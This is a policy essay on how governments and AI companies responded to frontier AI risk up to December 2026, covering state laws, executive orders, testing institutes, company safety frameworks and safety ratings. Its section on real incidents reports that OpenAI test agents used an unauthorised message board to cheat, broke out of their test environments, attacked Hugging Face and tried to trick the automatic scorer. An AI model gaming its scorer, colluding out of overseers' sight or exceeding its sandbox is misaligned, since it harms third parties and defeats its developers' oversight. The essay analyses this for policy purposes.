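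The margin overstates senators' support for AI regulation. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years had just collapsed, and once the ban was sure to lose, even its supporters voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, was worried mainly about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Concern about these familiar harms also preserved the states' power to make rules about catastrophic risks from AI.

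Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, this time by executive order. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objected that state laws are hard for start-ups to comply with and reach beyond state borders. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but only a court or Congress can set such laws aside, and states kept passing them.

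The European Commission also proposed delaying parts of its AI Act in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member governments agreed the following year. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how companies could comply were not ready. The Commission had requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament counted only one finished standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gave Brussels more time.

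The delay matters less for loss of control than it may seem, because the dates for the chapter on general-purpose models did not change. But the Commission has not requested standards for those models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give a company the same legal assurance of compliance that standards would.

### What the institutes can spend

A government can keep an institute open but underfund it. The British AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives that sum as $161 million, which would make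 the annual budget about $89 million at the same exchange rate.

CAISI's British counterpart has six to nine times its budget, in an economy about an eighth the size. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, puts CAISI's latest allocation at $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for the work the administration has given it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

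The companies spend far more. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported capital spending of $52.5 billion in 2024. At that rate it spends the British institute's annual budget in about 15 hours, and CAISI's in two or three. This comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because most of Alphabet's money goes on data centres that serve customers, and an inspector doesn't need to spend as much as the builder. It may be better to compare the British institute's budget with the cost of a single model. Altman has said that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than the institute has for a year of testing every company's models.

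Besides its money problems, CAISI appears to have stopped publishing its evaluations. In June 2026 Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to have it resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A testing body that doesn't publish its findings can still advise officials, but it does little to inform voters or other countries.

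### California and New York try again

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their report appeared in June 2025, and on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the country and describes the vetoed bill, SB 1047, as a stricter version.

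SB 53 uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, though that order is no longer in force. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and protect employees who report dangers. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, they must also send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition includes incidents caused by a model evading its developer's control. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

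Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks it. Officials can then use what they learn to write stricter rules. The argument is reasonable if there is time to pass a second law, and if companies must disclose the events officials most need to learn from.

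In July 2026, during SB 53's first year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, probably because SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. The company had opposed the law but has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Singer and his co-authors also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

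New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, just over a week after Trump's order against state laws, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). But she had already agreed with legislators to rewrite it, and the rewrite removed the ban. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists other changes: the maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, the Act now covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

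The rewritten Act does go further than California's law in places. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A company meets this licence-like requirement by filing a form and paying a fee, without having to show that its model is safe.

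New York is now hiring people to enforce the Act. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported in September that the new oversight office had hired a deputy director, fifteen months after the legislature passed the bill. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that in November the state's attorney general set up an enforcement unit and the oversight office opened registration. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would weaken America in the AI race. That worry would be fair if every state wrote its own rules, but the amendments brought New York's law close to California's, and Illinois has since copied much of the design.

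A state fine alone can be too small to deter a large company. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could gain $50 million by skipping a test that its own published framework promises. A $1 million fine, which is less than an hour's revenue, would not outweigh that gain even if the company were certain to be caught. The European maximum for the same company is $300 million, so skipping the test would stop paying once the chance of the full fine exceeded one in six. Bad publicity and lawsuits on other grounds could cost an American company far more than the state's fine. In November 2026, for example, California sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

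### Which measures had force

| Measure | Level of response | What it could compel | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Attention | Nothing | Later summits dropped "safety" from their names |
| US executive order, 2023 | Action | Reports and test results | Repealed January 2025 |
| UK institute, 2023 | Action | Nothing; companies give access voluntarily | Renamed, with a growing budget |
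| US institute, 2023 | Action, on a small scale | Nothing; companies give access voluntarily | Renamed, with $10–15 million a year |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | Attention and some joint testing | Nothing | Also dropped "safety" from its name |
| China's generative AI rules, 2023 | Action, mostly about content | Assessment and filing before public release | In force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Action, with the strongest powers over frontier models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, withdrawal | In force for frontier models, delayed for other uses |
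| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Action by the legislature only | Audits, shutdown ability, no unreasonably dangerous releases | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Action | Published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Action | Much the same, plus registration | Takes effect January 2027 |

No government responded adequately, because none had a demanding enough safety standard or good evidence that the companies' own precautions were sufficient. The European Commission came closest, because EU law gives it the power to order a model off the market, but that power had not yet taken effect by the end of 2025.

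The fastest Western measures were also the easiest to undo. Biden's executive order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release and lasted fifteen months. The duties in the EU AI Act took almost three years to apply and have so far survived. The RAISE Act will take effect 49 months after ChatGPT's release, about the length of the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. If governments respond to the next surprise at the same pace, a lasting rule may come too late, and the next president could cancel a quicker one.

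### What each side can fairly claim

The timing of the government response supports Schubert and Barnett. Governments founded institutes, required reports and passed laws before AI had caused a catastrophe, and several of these measures refer specifically to self-replication or loss of control. Pessimists had expected officials to wait for serious harm or to regulate only familiar dangers. In Hobbhahn's story, legislators pass no major law even after a thousand people die. In reality, two states passed laws although no rogue or weaponised model had killed anyone. The response also continued after setbacks. Newsom's veto led to another bill within a year, and both institutes kept testing models after they were renamed.

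The record supports the pessimists on whether the government response would last, and mostly supports them on its substance. Barnett expected the response to grow as AI improved, but the US federal government dropped its only binding rules for AI models even as the models became much better during 2024 and 2025. State bills also became weaker before they passed. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden some releases, but the laws that the two states eventually adopted mainly require companies to describe their own precautions, which a company that was already careful could do with little extra work. No country accepted limits on its own AI developers in return for limits on a rival's.

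Barnett's more specific forecast, which is still open, gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models. SB 53 is a step in that direction because it requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model will get around human oversight, but it lets them choose the tests.

However, a period without disasters is weak evidence about whether the retreat was justified. An official who saw models improve for two years without a disaster could reasonably conclude that the alarm of 2023 had been premature, while someone who thinks the danger was growing all along would call the retreat complacent. Both would have expected a cautious government to do more once AI systems began to cause real incidents.

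## What did governments do once AI systems caused real incidents?

Before 2026, people could only guess how governments would respond to an AI warning shot, meaning an incident that does limited harm but shows that much larger harm is possible. Two events that year provide some evidence. In April, Anthropic announced a model that was exceptionally good at hacking into computers, and in July, OpenAI's agents hacked into another company.

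### The two events

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in the week of 6 April. According to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026), the company held back from a broad release because it said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The launch gave officials a concrete reason to expect harm once criminals or hostile states had a similar model, though it was not strictly a warning shot, because the model had harmed nobody.

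The July event fits the definition better. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with each agent confined to its own test environment. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, so it was a real case of misalignment outside the laboratory.

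The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from those seven days. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had used such message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators' agreement with the company also did not cover how well its safeguards worked. Officials could therefore learn a lot from the report about why the agents attacked, but little about whether OpenAI could prevent another such attack. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

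The attack took place on 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it suspected an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own, according to a congressional letter on Representative Casar's website. Within two weeks, The Jerusalem Post reported, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three companies' systems.

### From Mythos to the June order

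Officials reacted to Mythos within days. On Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed the meeting on television. Ten days later Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House. By then several agencies wanted access to Mythos to strengthen their own defences, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). They wanted it even though the Pentagon was in a legal fight with the company.

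Writing a policy took longer. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf dispute in which Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. The White House postponed an executive order again on 21 May, and Trump signed it on 2 June.

Under the 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids, and may choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according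 to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and fix software flaws.

All of this concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its operators. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards security against attackers. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for the new work.

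On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government went much further. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including people abroad and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that another American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The warning came from Amazon's chief executive, according to The Next Web (2026).

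On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Within 18 days, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a frontier model and Anthropic had improved it. Few people who expected institutions to fail would have predicted this from an administration opposed to AI regulation.

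### A voluntary scheme that companies can hardly refuse

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Both descriptions are accurate, because Conner is describing what happens to a company that refuses rather than what the law requires.

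A president needs authority from Congress to make developers obtain licences, and Congress had not given it. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies instead on broad executive discretion and avoids the usual rulemaking process. But the government can also hurt a company by restricting exports or cancelling contracts, and Anthropic's experience in June showed the rest of the industry that officials would use such powers.

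On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners rather than to the public, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner.

A company might accept such a request to avoid the risk of a longer ban. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, while Anthropic's models were banned for 18. If every lost day costs the same, a company should accept a 12-day delay when it sees more than a two-thirds chance that refusing would bring an 18-day ban. A ban probably costs more per day than a delay, since it also cuts off existing customers. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to about 22 percent. So the government can get companies to comply without threatening them openly, or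 even being very likely to punish a refusal.

Still, this system lacks several features of proper licensing. Developers outside the process cannot read the standard, and companies have no clear right of appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. Conner worries that a president could favour a political ally or punish a critic, and points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models. He allows that the restriction may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't tell how far safety motivated it, so it is weaker evidence that governments respond to danger.

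The legal basis is also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated remote use of a model as an export, and that the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggest it isn't one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June directive. If a court rules that export law doesn't cover remote access, refusing the government's requests will become much less risky.

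The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. A review shortly before release does nothing about what a model does months earlier, while its developer is still testing it. The government approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, and the attack began the next day. Greenblatt's evidence suggests that one version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the agents' activity. Most of the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. Three months earlier, officials had prepared for criminals misusing a released model, but in this case unreleased models attacked a company on their own.

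### After the break-in

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that CAISI, the federal testing centre, could "certainly benefit" from more resources but found hiring difficult (Whitford, *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, 2026). A day later, the White House said that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, knew about the incident and was monitoring it (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026).

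Others wanted more than monitoring. On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter telling Trump that the warning shot could not have been clearer. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House security subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, including an explanation of why it had not noticed the activity sooner. The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, blamed the limited response on Trump's ties to the technology industry.

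The framework of 3 August came 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the June order had already set its deadline, so it was not really a response to the break-in. For most of the next two months the administration resisted new measures. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Amodei had also urged companies to slow down before Trump's post. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes both events.

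Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to take four steps:

1. Put technical safety controls in place.
2. Set up an internal team to monitor model safety.
3. Hire an independent external auditor.
4. Give a committee of the board of directors the job of reviewing the results.

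On the same day, 29 September, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The text adds that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

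Trump expects the companies to police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He told reporters that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to do so. The case of anaesthesia suggests he is partly right. But anaesthetists faced lawsuits and a published standard, and the accord creates neither. A company that finds a fault in a rival's safeguards may also prefer to save money in the same way.

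On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to watch over AI. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). They have 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

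On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors have no date by which they must finish their work, so a company could meet every 2026 deadline before anyone has inspected its models.

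The dates do make the accord more useful, because in September nobody could have said whether a company was late. In January, journalists and members of Congress will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. That will be a fair test of whether voluntary agreements can embarrass a company into doing more than it had planned.

### Congress

Within days of the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or switch them off. According to Lieu's office, the bill would also have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security.

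None of the bills became law before the midterm elections on 3 November. When Congress returned from its summer break in mid-September, the House had four legislative days left. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, while a fellow Republican wanted a special session on AI. Democrats also disagreed with each other. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, wanted to ban superintelligent AI, while others wanted only stricter safety reviews. Responsibility for AI is also split among many committees that rarely act together, much as no single agency was responsible for some financial risks before 2008.

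The Senate came closer to an agreement. Its negotiators discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 16 September a coalition that included ARI and Consumer Reports urged senators to make safety standards and independent audits mandatory, and to let states go further. The same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that almost no time was left to act before the elections. On 29 September, the day Trump announced the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections.

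A single senator's objection also stopped a bill on reviewing AI models. The Senate can skip its usual procedure and pass a bill quickly only if none of its hundred members objects, so it may fail to take a precaution even when most members favour it.

By early December, there were three proposals more ambitious than earlier ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

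| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Before release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
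| Distinctive power | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow | A full licensing system | The least prescriptive of the three |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company's own staff could use them, so the Act could catch the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. It would also hold developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders. Under the Act, CAISI could require companies to keep a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other provisions would start only after 18 months.

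The MONITOR Act would put something like the existing informal system into law, with approval before each release. This would address much of Conner's complaint, because Congress would have openly granted the power and could limit it. The bill also shows how far the debate had moved since California and New York rejected bans on unreasonably dangerous releases. Unlike the Senate's September draft, none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

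But sponsors can write a strong bill because they don't expect it to pass. Only the SAFE AI Act has any Republican support, from a single backer so far. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which should make hearings easier to arrange and votes easier to win. To enact a bill, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and on the day of the accord he promised never to stifle the technology. A milder bill based on the accord's four steps might have better prospects, since Trump has already signed a text that suggests such a bill.

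### The states and other countries

States could act without waiting for the federal government. In July the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028. They will be compulsory, unlike the accord's audits, but will start more than a year later. The law was probably not a response to the break-in, because a legislature could hardly have written and passed it in the ten days between OpenAI's disclosure and the end of the month. It is better evidence that a government can act without an incident.

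California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the suit succeeds, it will make careless testing more expensive for every developer. But a court case can take years, and it punishes a company for past conduct rather than setting a rule for future experiments.

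European Union officials could also put pressure on a developer soon after the break-in without first passing a law, because their power to enforce the EU's rules for frontier models began in August 2026. Australia has announced legislation, so it is a step behind governments that already had rules in force.

Washington's approach may also make it harder for other governments to test models. It has asked to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, the best-funded public testing body in the world, could need American permission to test them. Testing second could also leave the British less time before release, and the two teams may look for different things.

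The main rivals cooperated a little. In late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything with China, because America was ahead.

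### How long did each step take?

The table counts days from 7 April, in the week Mythos appeared, and from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. It covers only the federal government.

| | Mythos Preview | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First official statement | At most 6 days: Hassett confirms the bank meeting | 1 day: a White House official discusses CAISI's resources |
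| First voluntary step | 56 days: the June executive order | 70 days: the September accord |
| First binding rule | 66 days: export controls on one company, which lasted 18 days | None after 137 days, on 5 December |

Counting from the start of the attack on 9 July would add 12 days to every figure for the break-in. Treating the August framework as a response to the break-in would put the first voluntary step at 13 days. The choice of starting point therefore changes the second row considerably but does not affect the last row.

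The government issued a binding rule about Mythos, which had hurt nobody, but none about the models that had broken into a company. One reason is that the Commerce Department could already treat access to Mythos as an export, though the legal theory was doubtful. No agency had an equally convenient power over how a company tests models on its own computers. Midterm elections also took up much of the autumn. OpenAI paused some of its training voluntarily, which may have made a federal order seem less urgent.

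### Whose predictions fit better?

The optimists were more accurate about timing. Officials warned the banks in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos, and restricted its successor within ten weeks. People also didn't forget the break-in as quickly as the characters in Hobbhahn's story forget a thousand deaths. Nearly five months later, members of Congress were still proposing stronger laws.

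The measures adopted so far address loss of control less directly than the proposals in Congress do. The June order deals with hacking, which security agencies already understood and had the staff to study. It also gives the NSA a larger role, which fits the view that agencies use new dangers to extend their existing powers. The accord's wording is broad enough to cover loss of control, but each company decides what its controls should be. In December, members of Congress proposed tests before internal use and limits on automated AI research, which address loss of control directly. If one of those bills passes in anything like its present form, the pessimists will have been wrong about which dangers governments would act on.

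The pessimists were closer to right about whether governments would learn from experience. By July the government had three months of experience with Mythos, a new executive order and a review process, yet it responded more slowly and weakly to the break-in than it had to Mythos. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos raised fears of misuse, while the break-in was a failure of control. But that difference is also worrying, since lessons from one kind of AI incident may not help with the next, much as the lessons of SARS applied poorly to COVID-19. The pessimists have also been closer to right about rival states so far, since an incident channel is far less than an agreement on limits.

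It is too early to judge whether the measures will last. The export controls ended after 18 days. Officials may have backed down, or they may have got what they wanted, since Anthropic had added safeguards by then.

The lack of a federal law is only weak evidence against the optimistic view. Congress took between one and two years to pass its main reforms after the Exxon Valdez ran aground and after Lehman Brothers collapsed. If the optimistic view gives a 20 percent chance of a binding federal law within 137 days of the break-in, and the pessimistic view gives 5 percent, someone who began with even odds between them should now lower the optimistic view from 50 to 46 percent. If the two views give a law by the end of 2027 chances of 70 and 25 percent, and Congress still hasn't passed one by then, the same person should put the optimistic view at 29 percent.

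## Do AI companies do the safety work without being made to?

Without a federal safety law, American AI companies largely decide for themselves how carefully to test and contain their models. They have strong commercial reasons for only some of this work.

### What a company gains from being careful

A company gains most from fixing faults that its customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files or invents test results, the customer complains and may move to a rival. The developer will look for the cause even if nobody there worries about catastrophe. The repair may also help with larger dangers, since a model is easier to supervise when its reports on its own work are honest.

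A company gains less from protecting outsiders, and rare disasters are easy to neglect. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. It saves society $100 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. But if the company would lose only $10 billion in lawsuits and lost sales, the safeguard saves it just $10 million a year, half of what it costs, and a manager who looks only at profit will leave it out. If the harm appears late, the people who saved the money may already have left.

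Competition can lead companies to skip even precautions that would save them more than they cost. In a simple example, two companies each earn 50 if they move at the same speed. Careful testing costs a company 5 and delays its release, so if only one company tests, it loses 15 to the other. Skipping testing also risks an accident. Each company that skips it causes an average loss of 6 to itself, 6 to its rival and 30 to outsiders. The rival loses money because the public blames the whole industry.

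| | B tests carefully | B skips the testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | A 45, B 45, outsiders 0 | A 24, B 59, outsiders −30 |
| A skips the testing | A 59, B 24, outsiders −30 | A 38, B 38, outsiders −60 |

Whatever B does, A earns 14 more by skipping the testing. Both companies therefore skip it, and each ends up 7 worse off than if both had been careful. A penalty of more than 14 for skipping would lead both to test. If customers were loyal enough that skipping won no business from the rival, each company would test without being made to, because testing costs 5 and spares the company a loss of 6.

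In an account reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a leading developer can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible methods work, which raises the standard for everyone. He adds that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, which also gives him a safety reason to build powerful models quickly. Rivals have copied the methods unevenly so far. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI compared four companies' safeguards against misuse, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two companies' safeguards held up and the other two were cheap to break.

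### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Leading developers made their first joint safety promises at the White House in July 2023. Before the Bletchley summit that autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described how a company could turn such promises into a procedure. The company would assess the risks, set danger thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each threshold, and be ready to pause development or release if the safeguards were missing. Being ready to pause is the most expensive of these steps, because a company can take the others without giving up a product.

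Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders may accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

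At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Four more companies signed later. Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to keep, and twelve of the twenty had done it roughly on time, by the spring of 2025.

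It is harder to tell who kept the rest of the promises, because the companies wrote their own thresholds and mostly reported on their own compliance. OpenAI (2025) did this in an update for the Paris summit that described its progress and reaffirmed its commitment. A company can also stay in compliance by changing what it promised. The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the payoff table, that clause protects a careful company from ending up with a payoff of 24. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to relax their standards.

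### What the ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all later weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

Some frameworks have meanwhile become more thorough. Google DeepMind's now covers misalignment, manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's covers loss of control. The Institute's panel of seven experts graded nine companies on the American school scale, using evidence up to 3 June 2026:

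| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | F | F |

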